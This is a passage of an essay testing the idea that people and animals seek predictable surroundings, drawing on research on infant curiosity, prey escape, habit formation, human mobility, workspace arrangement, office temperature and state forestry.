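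*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that children are also least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity, and that adults favour images of medium complexity. But *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* found that the number of edges in a picture, which correlates with how complex adults judge it to be, affected how long older infants looked, but not how long younger infants or toddlers did. A picture with many edges needn't be surprising, so this doesn't directly test the same idea. *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* found no sign that a regular rhythm attracts attention, even when the researchers doubled its speed. A perfectly regular rhythm soon becomes very predictable, so under Kidd and colleagues' account it shouldn't hold attention for long.

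### Exploring now to predict later

To get better at predicting the world, people and animals have to explore things they can't yet predict. Curiosity could therefore serve a drive towards predictability, since exploring brings uncertainty now but better predictions later. This explanation could be stretched to fit any behaviour, because almost anything might teach an animal something. But it does imply that interest should last only while there is something to learn.

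The infant experiments don't fully test this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each box contains a toy. Every opening gives about 1 bit of surprise, near the level that held the infants' attention best. An infant that simply likes moderate surprise could watch the boxes indefinitely, but one that watches in order to predict better should lose interest once it has learned that the chance is a half, because further openings won't improve its predictions. Poli and colleagues reported in 2020 that how long eight-month-olds kept watching a sequence depended partly on how much they were still learning from it, which supports the reply.

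Young songbirds are also at least a partial example of animals seeking variety. A young zebra finch sings highly variable notes for weeks while its song gradually comes to resemble one it has heard from an adult. In a 2005 study, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee temporarily silenced a region of the forebrain in young finches, and the song immediately became much more regular. Part of the brain therefore adds variation to the song, so the variation isn't due only to poor control of the voice.

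This variation lets a bird find out which versions work better. Adult Bengalese finches' songs vary only slightly from one performance to the next. In an experiment reported in 2007, Tumer and Brainard played a burst of noise whenever a finch sang a particular syllable on one side of a chosen pitch. The birds shifted the syllable towards the pitches that didn't set off the noise. A bird that sang the syllable identically every time could not have discovered that another pitch avoided the noise.

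Most of the variation in a zebra finch's song disappears as the bird grows up, as we would expect if the variation is for learning. But the bird is learning to sing well, and better prediction may be only a means to that. The bird is also varying its own behaviour, while its surroundings stay the same.

Other cases fit less well. The student who kept asking for the same talk could hardly have been learning to predict it. People who had already tried every shock kept pressing the buttons, often many times, and the mink in bare cages made contact sooner even with unpleasant things, including a glove they already knew. They may have wanted stimulation, excitement or something to do. The monkeys are harder to judge, because a view of a laboratory can keep providing new information for a long time, and Butler's experiment didn't separate that information from the pleasure of looking.

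Even where the reply works, it supports a drive to learn about the world, while Sotala's proposal is about making the world simpler. The two can conflict. An infant that turned every box into one with a permanent toy would soon have nothing interesting to watch. (Theories in which the brain tries to minimise surprise have a related problem explaining why anyone leaves a dark room.) But a person can want a house that is always warm and still want new books to read in it. These experiments count against a desire to make everything as predictable as possible, but they are compatible with a narrower drive to keep particular things steady, such as warmth, food or safety.

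### Being unpredictable to an opponent

A hare zigzags mainly to escape predators, rather than to learn. In papers from 1967 and 1970, the biologists Humphries and Driver called erratic escape "protean" behaviour, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who changed shape to avoid capture. They argued that prey move irregularly so that predators can't predict their path. Some moths, for example, loop or dive erratically when they hear a bat close by.

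If a hare chased by a dog makes five turns and is equally likely to go left or right at each, it has 32 possible routes, and the dog faces 5 bits of uncertainty. If the hare always alternated between left and right, the dog could predict every turn after the first.

Moore and colleagues used entropy in this way in a 2017 study of desert rodents, and found that jerboas, which hop on two legs, moved less predictably than four-legged rodents in the same area. The jerboas also seemed less anxious in the open, as they might if they were better at escaping. But hopping on two legs may help in other ways, and a sharp turn can save an animal from a heavier predator that can't turn as tightly, even if the predator expects the turn. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, an experiment would have to compare regular and irregular turns of the same sharpness.

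By being unpredictable, the hare makes the dog's surroundings harder to predict. The hare might still want its own surroundings to be simple. But two agents' interests can be directly opposed, so a general drive towards predictability wouldn't necessarily make the world they share more predictable.

A Go player who is losing goes further by complicating the game, which makes it harder for both players to predict. Sotala recognised this exception, and an example shows why it can be sensible. Suppose a player expects to lose by 10 points if the game stays quiet, and the possible results form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of winning is about 2%. Starting a complicated fight increases the expected loss to 13 points, but it also raises the standard deviation to 15 points, so the chance of winning rises to about 19%.

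The fight also makes the result less predictable, raising its entropy from about 0.16 bits to 0.71. The losing player accepts this because the predictable result is a defeat, much as a hungry bird can do better at a variable feeding site. The opponent's chance of winning falls from 98% to 81%, so the opponent should try to keep the game simple, even if that means giving up a few points.

Each player wants to win, and whether a simpler game helps depends on the score. Neither needs to care about predictability for its own sake. This limits Sotala's claim more than curiosity does, because an agent that explores may still want a predictable world in the end, but a player who is losing has a reason to make the game less predictable and no reason to make it simpler again until their position improves.

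## Human habits and the settings that support them

People repeat many of the same actions in the same places every day, though they also look for new things to see and do. Psychologists call a repeated action a habit when the setting has come to prompt it. A habit depends on its setting staying much the same, so someone with many habits has a reason to keep their surroundings steady. It is less clear whether people act on that reason or just form habits where their surroundings are already steady.

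### How a setting comes to prompt an action

Suppose someone decides to take a vitamin pill after breakfast. For the first few mornings they have to remember to do it. If they keep doing it in the same kitchen, clearing the table starts to remind them, and eventually they reach for the bottle while thinking about something else. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a learned association between a context and a behaviour. The context triggers an impulse to act, though the person can still decide against it.

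*Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) distinguishes between starting an action out of habit and carrying one out by habit. For example, a driver may think hard about whether to visit a friend, then work the pedals without thinking. Someone else may turn on the television automatically when they get home, then choose carefully what to watch.

A setting can change somewhat and still support a habit. According to *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), it is stable enough if it offers the same cues for the action and suits the person's goals equally well. A kitchen with new curtains, for example, still supports the habit of making tea. A habit therefore needs only a few features of the setting to stay constant, and the rest can be complicated and changeable.

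How much stability matters also seems to depend on the action. *Habits, Quick and Easy*, a survey of 25 behaviours, found that people rated exercise, handwashing, smoking and taking medication as more automatic when they did them often and in stable settings. But a stable setting mattered less for handwashing among people who thought it was simple.

### How much of daily life is habitual

Wood, Quinn and Kashy gave students watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. They counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. In a second study, letting students list several things they were doing at once raised the share of habits, as the researchers had expected, because people asked for a single action tend to name one that needs their attention. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat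 performance*, put the share of actions that were habits at about 45%, based on studies that also included people who weren't students.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) sent adults six messages a day for a week. Each time, people reported what they were doing, how automatically they had started it, how automatically they were doing it, and whether they had meant to do it.

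| Study | People | What counted as a habit | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, first study | 70 students | done almost daily, usually in the same place | 35% |
| Wood and colleagues, second study | 209 students | the same | 43% |
| Rebar and colleagues | 105 adults | started automatically, by the person's own rating | 65% |
| Rebar and colleagues | the same 105 adults | carried out automatically, by the person's own rating | 88% |

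These figures don't show that people have become more habitual since 2002, because the studies measured different things. Someone who eats lunch at the same desk every day but thinks hard about what to order has a habit by the diary measure but may not have one by the rating. Someone who checks their phone without thinking, but in different places, has a habit by the rating but may not by the diary measure. The rating results also depend on the cutoff researchers choose for a habit. McLaurin and colleagues, who appear to have studied the same 105 people, report an average habit rating of 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

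The diaries support the idea that habits need less thought. In the first study, students were thinking about something unrelated during 60% of their habits and 29% of their other actions. In the second, the figures were 51% and 36%. The students also felt less stressed during habits. However, they rated their habits as easier than their other actions, so the kind of action may explain some of the difference.

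Most habits also seem to be things people want to do. In Rebar and colleagues' study, people had intended 76% of their actions, and CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) reports that 46% were both habitual and intended. If the 46% refers to actions that people started out of habit, another 19% of all actions were habitual but unintended. Some of the regularity in a person's day is therefore unintended at the time.

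If habits save effort, people should rely on them more when they are tired. McLaurin and colleagues found that people's actions were slightly more habitual when they were sleepier than usual, although this explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of how habitual the actions were. People who were generally sleepier than others did not act more habitually.

Habits can save mental effort even in a complicated environment, as long as the relevant cues stay the same. A commuter can walk to the station out of habit even in a large city. Habits are therefore good evidence that people limit how much they think, but that fits a general drive for efficiency at least as well as it fits Sotala's proposal.

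### How long a habit takes to form

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action and do it once a day for 84 days. Each volunteer tied the action to a daily event, for example by eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. They regularly answered questions about how automatic the action felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42.

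The researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the score on day x, a is the level at which it stops rising, b is the total rise, and c is how fast the person approaches that level. The middle values were about a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Someone with these values would start at 5, gain half the total rise in the first 17 days and half the remainder in the next 17, and reach 95% of the final level after about 68 days. Early repetitions therefore do much more to build a habit than later ones.

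The median time to reach 95% was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are extrapolated from the curve. These figures are based only on the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who provided enough data. Many of the others had done their chosen action less consistently. Rebar mentions a 2021 study with a wider range, from 4 to 335 days.

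Missing a single day seems to do little harm to a new habit. Lally and colleagues found 140 occasions when someone missed a day after doing the action three days in a row. The score fell by an average of only 0.29 points, and it generally recovered once the person resumed. These results count against William James's 1890 claim that a new habit needs unbroken repetition, but they don't show how much a longer break would matter.

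Scores like these depend on people's own impressions. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues, used automatic records instead. The data covered more than 30,000 gymgoers and 3,000 hospital workers, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*. The hospital workers wore badges that recorded when they washed their hands.

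Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, measured habit by how well they could predict each person's behaviour from its context. They fitted a separate model for each person, starting with many possible clues, such as the day of the week or the time since the last gym visit, and dropping those that added little. A gym model's score is, in effect, how often it gives a higher chance of a visit to a day when the person went than to a day when they didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone who goes every Monday and Tuesday and never on other days would score 1.

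They tracked this score and treated the point where it levelled off as the point where the habit had formed. Going to the gym typically took months to become a habit, while washing hands in the hospital took weeks. The difference is plausible, since a hospital worker may have dozens of chances to wash their hands in a single shift. But some workers probably washed their hands habitually before they got the badges, so they may have needed less time. The researchers assumed that the new system made these workers rebuild the habit.

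A high score shows that behaviour follows its context, but not necessarily that it is automatic. A parent who goes to the gym every Tuesday during a child's swimming lesson may plan each visit carefully and still be easy to predict. Camerer (2021), who also treats predictability as a mark of habit, cites a definition that requires habits to be fairly insensitive to changes in reward as well. The gym data offer some evidence of this insensitivity, because the more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged extra visits.

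In any case, the researchers were getting better at predicting the gymgoers, which doesn't mean that the gymgoers' own surroundings had become more predictable.

### Whether people keep settings steady for their habits

Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed the exercise, newspaper-reading and television habits of students moving to another university, which changes many of their settings at once. The habits survived only when relevant parts of the setting stayed the same. For example, students who had read the newspaper with other people tended to keep the habit if they still read it with others at the new university.

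In some cases, students who lost the old cues for exercising or reading newspapers began to act on their current intentions rather than from habit. The move also changed some of those intentions, but this alone couldn't explain why the habits broke down.

The study is good evidence that habits depend on stable settings, but it doesn't show that people make their settings stable in order to have habits. The students had chosen to move, and gave up many familiar cues at once. They presumably thought the new university was worth it. Some may have looked for a similar gym or group of friends, but they would have had other reasons to want those.

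People arrange some cues deliberately, for instance by always leaving their keys in the same place, and organisations write routines down. But many of the settings that support everyday habits are steady for other reasons. A kitchen stays in the same place because moving it is expensive, and a workplace opens at eight because an employer chose that time. Someone can form dozens of habits around these settings without making their surroundings any steadier.

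Wood, Quinn and Kashy's diary studies give no support to the idea that people form habits because they like order. If they did, people who like order more should have more habits. The students in the studies filled in personality questionnaires, including one on their need for structure. In the first study, the share of a student's actions that were habits was weakly related to how much they enjoyed thinking and how much they tended to form opinions, and to no other trait. In the second, larger study, it was not related to any trait. This is a rough test, because a questionnaire may miss a preference that shows up in behaviour, and students may have too little control over their days to act on such a preference.

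Mazar (2022) cites research in which people with more routine in their lives felt more secure and found life more meaningful. If routine causes these feelings, people have a reason to want it beyond the effort it saves. However, causation could run the other way, because a secure job and a settled home make a routine easier to keep.

A more direct test would offer people two new workplaces that were equally pleasant and convenient. One would let them keep their old routines, while the other would require new but equally regular ones. People who chose the first might only want to avoid weeks of relearning. A second test could offer people with no habits to protect a choice between a steady workplace and a changing one, with the work taking the same effort in both. A preference for the steady one would be better evidence that they valued steadiness itself.

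### Paying people to exercise at a fixed time

*Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* (Beshears, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on whether exercising at the same time every day is the best way to keep exercising, as it might be if stable cues help habits form. The researchers paid some people only for gym visits within a two-hour window they had planned for each day. They paid others for each day they went, whatever the time. Katherine Milkman, one of the researchers, writes in *How to Change* (2021) that the participants were more than 2,500 Google employees and that the payments lasted a month.

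The people with a fixed window went less often than those with a free choice of time, both while the payments lasted and after they stopped. The difference during the payments isn't surprising, because any visit that earned money under the fixed rule would also have earned it under the flexible one, as would many others. The later difference is more informative, because by then nobody was getting paid.

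People with flexible times might have exercised more after the payments ended only because they had exercised more during them. Beshears and colleagues therefore compared groups that had exercised about equally often during the payments. People with a fixed window still cut back more afterwards.

A possible reason, based on Milkman's account, is that people in the fixed group formed a lasting habit of going at their planned time but tended not to go at all when they missed it. Those in the flexible group often had a usual time too, but they also went at other times.

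An example shows how this could outweigh the benefit of a stronger habit. Suppose a planned time is free on three days out of five. Someone who goes only at that time makes three visits at most. Someone who goes at that time on just 80% of those three days, but finds another time on half of the days they don't, averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.7 visits. The flexible person has a less regular timetable but exercises more, because a meeting or a late train is less likely to make them miss the whole day.

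Less rigid regularity may be common among people who already use gyms. Caltech reports that 69% of the gymgoers in Buyalskaya and colleagues' data were more likely to go on the same days of the week, but that time of day had no effect on whether the habit formed.

Observational evidence is more favourable to stable settings. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* reports that, in two datasets, people who did a new action in a more stable context found it more automatic and were more likely to meet their goals. Most were young people who had planned a once-a-day habit. People with orderly weeks can more easily keep both the setting and the action regular, so the stable context may not have caused all of the difference.

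The two findings can also both be true, because the exercise trial varied only when people exercised. People in the flexible group may well have had other steady cues, such as a familiar gym, a packed bag or a colleague who went with them. The result is evidence against adding a strict timetable, at least for office workers with some control over their hours, but it doesn't show that stability is useless.

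The trial counts more heavily against a strong version of Sotala's proposal. The fixed schedule was more regular, but participants on it did less of what they had signed up to do. Beshears and colleagues chose the rules, so the trial doesn't show which schedule people would have picked. It does show that an agent who always preferred the more predictable schedule would sometimes do less of what they intended.

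### How predictable people's movements are

Mobile phone records show how habitual people's movements are. *Limits of predictability in human mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) estimated that an ideal method could correctly guess a typical phone user's location 93% of the time. This upper limit was much the same for people with very different travel patterns. The study used three months of records for 50,000 people picked at random from 10 million, according to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

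The estimate starts from entropy. Song and colleagues measured how uncertain a person's next recorded location is, given the order of all the previous ones. For a typical user, this came to about 0.8 bits. They then used a standard result, Fano's inequality, to convert it into the best possible success rate, Π, for a person who visits N places:

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

S is the entropy, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess will be right, which equals −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The last term accounts for the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. With 64 places and a success rate of 93%, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42 bits, or roughly 0.8 in total. If the same person were equally likely to be in any of the 64 places, the entropy would be 6 bits.

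The headline figure overstates how predictable people are. It is an upper limit that no actual method had reached. The records also show only which phone mast a person was near, so someone who walked from a shop to the café next door would usually seem not to have moved.

A larger problem is that people stay put for most of the day. If someone moves five times in 24 hours, a forecaster who always guesses that they are where they were an hour ago will be right 19 times out of 24, or 79% of the time, without knowing anything about their habits. *From A to B* (2016) re-examines the high limits using GPS traces from 604 people. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017) instead ignored how long people stayed in each place, and estimated that the next place a person goes can be predicted at most about 71% of the time.

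*Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* tracked more than 400 people and found that visits to new places, and to places they went to only once, were among the main limits on predicting their movements. This fits the evidence that people want some variety, although people also make one-off visits for practical reasons, such as seeing a dentist.

People's regular movements are weak evidence that they seek predictability. Most people sleep at home because their bed is there, and go to the same office because they work there. They already know where they will be at ten tomorrow morning, so a perfect forecast of their movements would hardly change what they do.

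Laura Alessandretti and colleagues reported in *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016) that people have about 25 familiar places at any one time, and that this number stays about the same while the places change. In the version published in 2018, a place counted as familiar if the person had been there at least twice in the previous 20 weeks and had spent an average of more than ten minutes a week there. The exact number depends partly on that definition.

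Suppose a person with 25 familiar places drops one each month and starts going to another. After a year, about half of the original places could be gone, but the person would still have 25. They could have made their life simpler by dropping places without replacing them, or more varied by adding places without dropping any.

Alessandretti and colleagues found that a shortage of time alone doesn't explain the pattern. People with more social contacts also had more familiar places, and the researchers suggest a link to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's idea that the mind can keep up only a limited number of relationships. If so, the number of familiar places may stay steady because people can't manage more, and someone who would like 40 could still end up with 25.

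## Arranging homes and workplaces

Habits depend on settings that stay much the same, and people keep some of those settings steady. They put the glasses back in the same cupboard and buy milk before it runs out. In the early 1990s, a few researchers in artificial intelligence became interested in this behavior because it makes planning easier. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) argued that people have often imposed the regularities we tend to think of as natural. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) added that an agent that acts in the same world for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. Sotala proposed a similar idea 25 years later.

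### Six kinds of stability

Hammond, Converse and Grass listed six things that people keep stable in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). Sotala quotes their list in *Simplifying the environment*. The pantry example below comes from Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis*, and the other examples come from the list.

| What stays stable | Everyday example | What the person no longer has to work out |
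|---|---|---|
| Location | putting the glasses in the same place after every wash | where the glasses are |
| Schedule | eating dinner at the same time every day | how to fit dinner around everything else |
| Resources | keeping the pantry stocked | whether there is enough food to cook a meal |
| Goals met together | checking the mail on the way into the building | when to check the mail |
| Plans | arriving at every conference as late as possible and leaving late on the last day | how to fit the journey around each programme |
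| Cues | leaving an important paper on the desk before going home | what to read the next morning |

Only some of these change the person's surroundings. Putting a glass away or restocking a shelf does, but checking the mail on the way in only makes the person's behaviour more regular. The conference plan suits almost any programme, so the traveller can cope with varied programmes without making them more alike.

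Hammond, Converse and Grass illustrated the idea with a program called FixPoint, which performed better over time as it stabilised its environment. In general, an agent that always returns a tool to the same place doesn't have to search for it next time. FixPoint shows that stabilising can help a program in the environment its designers gave it. But this early AI work described human practice without measuring it, so it doesn't show how often people stabilise their surroundings or what they would give up to do so.

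Other AI researchers thought people needed less stability than this. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, agreed that daily life is almost entirely routine, but argued that people get through it mainly by improvising. They can keep deciding afresh what to do because human activity has already made the world fairly benign. Other people created many of the regularities they use. For example, Agre and Horswill point out that shoppers don't have to remember where a particular grocery shop keeps its butter, because every shop has a dairy section they can recognise from a distance.

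### When a fixed place for the keys pays off

Suppose a set of keys is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and the owner checks them one at a time. The average number of looks is

(1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5

Suppose a person's keys are equally likely to be in any of eight places. Checking one place at a time, the person needs an average of 4.5 looks to find them. If the keys always hang on the same hook, the person needs only one look, and the entropy of the keys' location falls from 3 bits to 0.

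To get this benefit, the owner has to hang the keys up after every use. If each look takes 10 seconds, the hook saves 35 seconds per search. If hanging the keys up takes 15 seconds longer than dropping them anywhere, the owner gains 20 seconds each time. If the hook takes 20 minutes to buy and put up, the owner recovers that time after 60 uses, which is a month at two uses a day. If hanging the keys up took more than 35 extra seconds, the owner would lose time with every use.

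The calculation changes if the keys move even on days when nobody needs them. Suppose a child plays with them every day and a parent hangs them up afterwards. This takes 15 seconds every day but saves 35 seconds only on days when someone needs the keys. Ignoring the cost of the hook, and assuming at most one search a day, the rule saves time overall only if someone needs them on more than three days a week.

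The hook is also worth much less to someone who already has fairly regular habits. An owner who leaves the keys on the kitchen table nine times out of ten, and looks there first, needs only 1.4 looks on average. The hook would save this person four seconds per search but take 15. They do better by learning where the keys usually are than by making the location perfectly predictable. They might still want the hook out of risk aversion, to avoid an eight-look search on the morning of a flight.

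An arrangement that helps with one task can also cause trouble elsewhere. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, Kirsh gives the example of chimpanzees leaving a stone where it is handy for cracking nuts, though the stone might also alert predators. Things kept on a hook by the front door are easy for a burglar to take.

### How people lay out their work

Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, argued that people continually rearrange objects while they work so that they have fewer options to choose between, can see what they need more easily, and have less to work out in their heads. He drew on videos of cooking, assembly and packing, informal observations in supermarkets and workshops, and experiments with the video game Tetris.

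One cook wanted to arrange sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around an oval platter she had never used before. She first laid out the slices of each vegetable in a row. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so the rows let her see how much of each vegetable was left without counting.

Laying out parts in order can save a lot of trial and error. Suppose a machine has ten parts that go together in only one order, and each part fits in only one place. Someone who has forgotten the order may need as many as 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tries to put it back together. If they laid the parts in a line as they took the machine apart, they need only ten. However, Kirsh notes that a long line is easy to kick out of order, so people with many parts are better off keeping them in compact groups.

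In Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into the gaps below. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 200 milliseconds, while imagining it turned takes 1,000 to 1,800. Players make a burst of turns about a second after a shape appears. Kirsh hypothesizes that they have not yet decided where to put the shape, and make extra turns to see how it would look so that they don't have to imagine it.

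Kirsh also suggests a way to separate the informational benefits of an action from its physical ones. He imagines an oracle that instantly answers any question about what to do or where something is. An action is purely informational if asking the oracle would work just as well. For example, the oracle could tell a cook which tomatoes are clean, but the cook would still have to slice them.

If they could ask an oracle, the cook would not need her rows, and the owner of the keys would have little use for a hook. These arrangements are better evidence for Sotala's proposal than nests and dams are, because people make them to deal with what they don't know or would otherwise have to work out. The efficiency objection still applies, since the arrangements save time and mental effort, and people may not want order for any other reason.

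It is also hard to tell from a video why someone put a thing where they did. One cook measured a piece of butter, cut most of the way through and laid her knife on it. Kirsh suggests that the knife marked the piece she had measured, but he accepts that putting it there also kept the counter clean and left the knife easy to pick up. Experimenters could give cooks butter with the measured piece already marked and see whether the cooks still put the knife on it. Kirsh mostly studied people who were good at their tasks. He also doubts that anyone could meaningfully estimate how much computation such arrangements save.

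A later experiment with virtual tools found similar behaviour. According to Near Future Laboratory's *Organizing artefacts in space* (2003), Biocca and colleagues asked people to repair equipment in a virtual environment, and the participants tended to place reference material, such as a clipboard, well within view.

Some skilled workers deliberately keep their surroundings less tidy than they could. Carpenters keep scraps of wood nearby because they may need one to protect a surface from a clamp. Flower arrangers keep discarded twigs in case one improves the design. Both accept some clutter because they can't foresee which pieces they will need, although too much would make the useful pieces hard to spot.

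People may also add objects to make a task simpler. If two dishes need the same bowl, the cook has to plan which to make first. Agre and Horswill observe that people usually avoid such problems by owning enough bowls. A second bowl adds one more thing to the cupboard, but it lets the cook make either dish without thinking about the other.

### Reminders and external memory

A reminder often works because it is out of place. Kirsh put a roll of film by the door so that he wouldn't leave without taking it to be developed. He might not have noticed it in a hallway full of boxes. He deliberately made the hallway less regular, but he needed the rest of it to be regular enough for the film to stand out.

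In the 1980s, the psychologist King Beach found that bartenders use differences between glasses in a similar way. As experienced bartenders heard an order, they lined up differently shaped glasses to remind themselves which drinks to make. When Beach gave them identical glasses, they did much worse. Beginners, who relied more on repeating the order to themselves, were about as accurate as before. Uniform glasses can't show which drink goes where, so the experienced bartenders made their task easier by keeping the glasses varied and putting them in a meaningful order.

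A fixed position doesn't always help people remember where something is. Kirsh describes experiments by Mark Lansdale in which people were surprisingly bad at recalling where icons had been on a screen. They complained that the locations were arbitrary, and did much better when they could use a system of locations that made sense for the objects. People may therefore find someone else's tidy desk harder to use than their own messy one.

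More recent experiments have tested when people choose to rely on reminders. In a 2020 study, Sam Gilbert and colleagues asked people to remember to move certain items on a screen in a special way. People could rely on their own memory and earn 10 points for each item they got right, or set up reminders and earn between 1 and 9 points for each. Suppose someone remembers 60% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders. Relying on memory earns this person an average of 6 points per item, so they should use reminders only when doing so earns more than 6.

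People chose reminders so often that they earned fewer points on average than they could have, partly because they underestimated their own memory. In another study published that year, Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert found that people overused reminders less when they earned money for their performance, which suggests that they had also been avoiding effort. Risk aversion may also have contributed, since reminders make the score more certain. People could overuse reminders for any of these reasons without having a general preference for predictable surroundings.

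### Indoor temperature

Heating a building is weak evidence of a wish for predictability, because people would want the warmth anyway. But many modern offices keep the temperature much steadier than people need for safety. If the occupants want this, they may like uniformity itself.

Engineers have long designed offices using a model that the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970. He based it on experiments in which people sat in climate chambers under steady conditions and rated how warm they felt. The model predicts the average rating on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), where 0 is neutral. Because it treats a neutral rating as ideal, designers have a reason to keep a building close to one temperature, after allowing for the occupants' clothing and activity.

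Field studies found that people in ordinary buildings accept more variation. In the late 1990s, Richard de Dear and Gail Brager analysed about 21,000 sets of measurements and ratings from 160 buildings around the world. For buildings that people cool by opening windows, they later summarised the results as

comfortable indoor temperature = 0.31 × average outdoor temperature + 17.8

with both temperatures in °C. When the outdoor average is 10°C, the formula gives 20.9°C. When it is 25°C, the formula gives about 25.6°C. About 80% of people should find temperatures within 3.5 degrees of these values acceptable, so the acceptable range is about 17.4–24.4°C in the first case and 22.1–29.1°C in the second.

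Lighter clothes and moving air explained only about half of this shift. De Dear and Brager attributed much of the rest to what people had come to expect. They also found that people in centrally air-conditioned buildings were about twice as sensitive to changes in indoor temperature as people in buildings with windows they could open. Keeping a building at a steady temperature may therefore make its occupants less tolerant of change and create some of the demand for steady temperatures. But nobody assigned people to buildings at random, and being able to open a window may itself make a warm room easier to accept.

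Tighter control doesn't seem to make people more satisfied. An international standard sorts buildings into three classes by how close the predicted rating stays to neutral: within 0.2 points for the strictest class, 0.5 for the next and 0.7 for the loosest. In 2010, Edward Arens and colleagues compared these classes using field data and found that occupants were no more satisfied in the strictest class than in the other two.

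Keeping the temperature steadier also uses more energy. In simulations of American offices published in 2015, Tyler Hoyt, Arens and Hui Zhang found that starting to cool at 25°C instead of 22.2°C cut cooling energy by an average of 29%. Occupants rarely choose an office's temperature or pay for the energy, so a narrow range is weak evidence of what they want. People in the same room also often prefer different temperatures, so a narrow range can't suit everyone. Occupants clearly want to avoid extreme heat and cold, but the narrow range seems to come more from engineering standards and central control than from their preferences.

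People can enjoy a change of temperature. In the 1970s the physiologist Michel Cabanac showed that cooling the skin feels pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is cold. A person who comes in from a hot street may enjoy a blast of cold air that would bother them an hour later. A room that always felt neutral would offer less of this pleasure.

All this shows that people tolerate variability, but not that they tolerate unpredictability. Indoor temperatures that follow the seasons are easy to anticipate, and people can dress for them. A better test would vary the temperature in two offices over the same comfortable range, on a published timetable in one and without notice in the other. People in both offices would need a jacket or a fan at their desks, so that they could stay comfortable without advance notice. If they still preferred the timetable, they would seem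 to value knowing what was coming.

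## States that standardise forests, land and names

States change people's surroundings on a much larger scale than the managers of an office building do, and the officials who order the changes often live far away. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that early modern rulers knew very little about their subjects, including where they lived, what land they held and how much it produced. Officials tried to make people and places what Scott called "legible", or easy to read and count from a distance, so that they could collect tax, raise armies and prevent revolts.

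Scott's cases involve three activities. Officials describe a varied world in simple categories, such as five sizes of tree. They rule by those categories, for instance by setting a tax per hectare. Sometimes they also change the world to fit the categories, for instance by replacing a mixed wood with rows of spruce. Only this third activity simplifies the environment itself. An official who only keeps records is learning about the forest, which remains as complicated as it was.

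### How German forests came to match the tables

Scott's best-known example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Their rulers earned money from timber and firewood and wanted to know how much they could cut each year without running out.

The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a way to count trees. His assistants walked side by side through a measured plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the right colour. If they set out with 200 nails of one colour and came back with 140, the plot had 60 trees of that size. Mathematicians calculated tables of the usable wood in a standard tree of each size. A forester could then use the counts and the tables to estimate the wood in a whole forest.

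The estimates were rough in an old mixed forest, where neighbouring trees differ in species, age and shape. Foresters made the estimates more accurate by felling the old trees, clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. All the trees in a plot were then the same age and grew at similar rates, so a forester who knew the planting date and the quality of the site could look up the volume of wood in a table.

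Even-aged plots also allowed a steady harvest. Suppose a forest covers 1,000 hectares and its trees are ready to cut at 100 years. The forester divides it into 100 plots of 10 hectares, then cuts and replants the oldest plot each year. The forest eventually has a plot of every age, though the trees within each plot are uniform. If a mature hectare holds 400 cubic metres of wood, the forest then yields 4,000 cubic metres every year.

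The new forests were less useful to the people who lived nearby. Environment, Law, and History (2013), a legal history blog, reviews the historian Joachim Radkau's account of the older system. Animals grazed among trees that villagers repeatedly cut back for firewood and charcoal, and local wood courts helped regulate who could use what. State foresters replaced this with a guarded forest of tall timber.

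### Land registers and the tax on windows

Officials found land as hard to make sense of as the old forests. In many villages, one family grew grain on a strip of land, other families' animals grazed it after the harvest, and someone else had a right to the fallen fruit. A land register usually reduces all this to a numbered parcel with one owner, who owes the tax.

A land register at first changes only the records, but if courts then recognise only the listed owner, other users can lose their rights, and the way people use the land becomes simpler too. Some governments also rearranged the fields. In Russia, reforms that began in 1906 under the prime minister Pyotr Stolypin encouraged peasants to exchange their scattered strips for a single farm, which was easier to map and tax.

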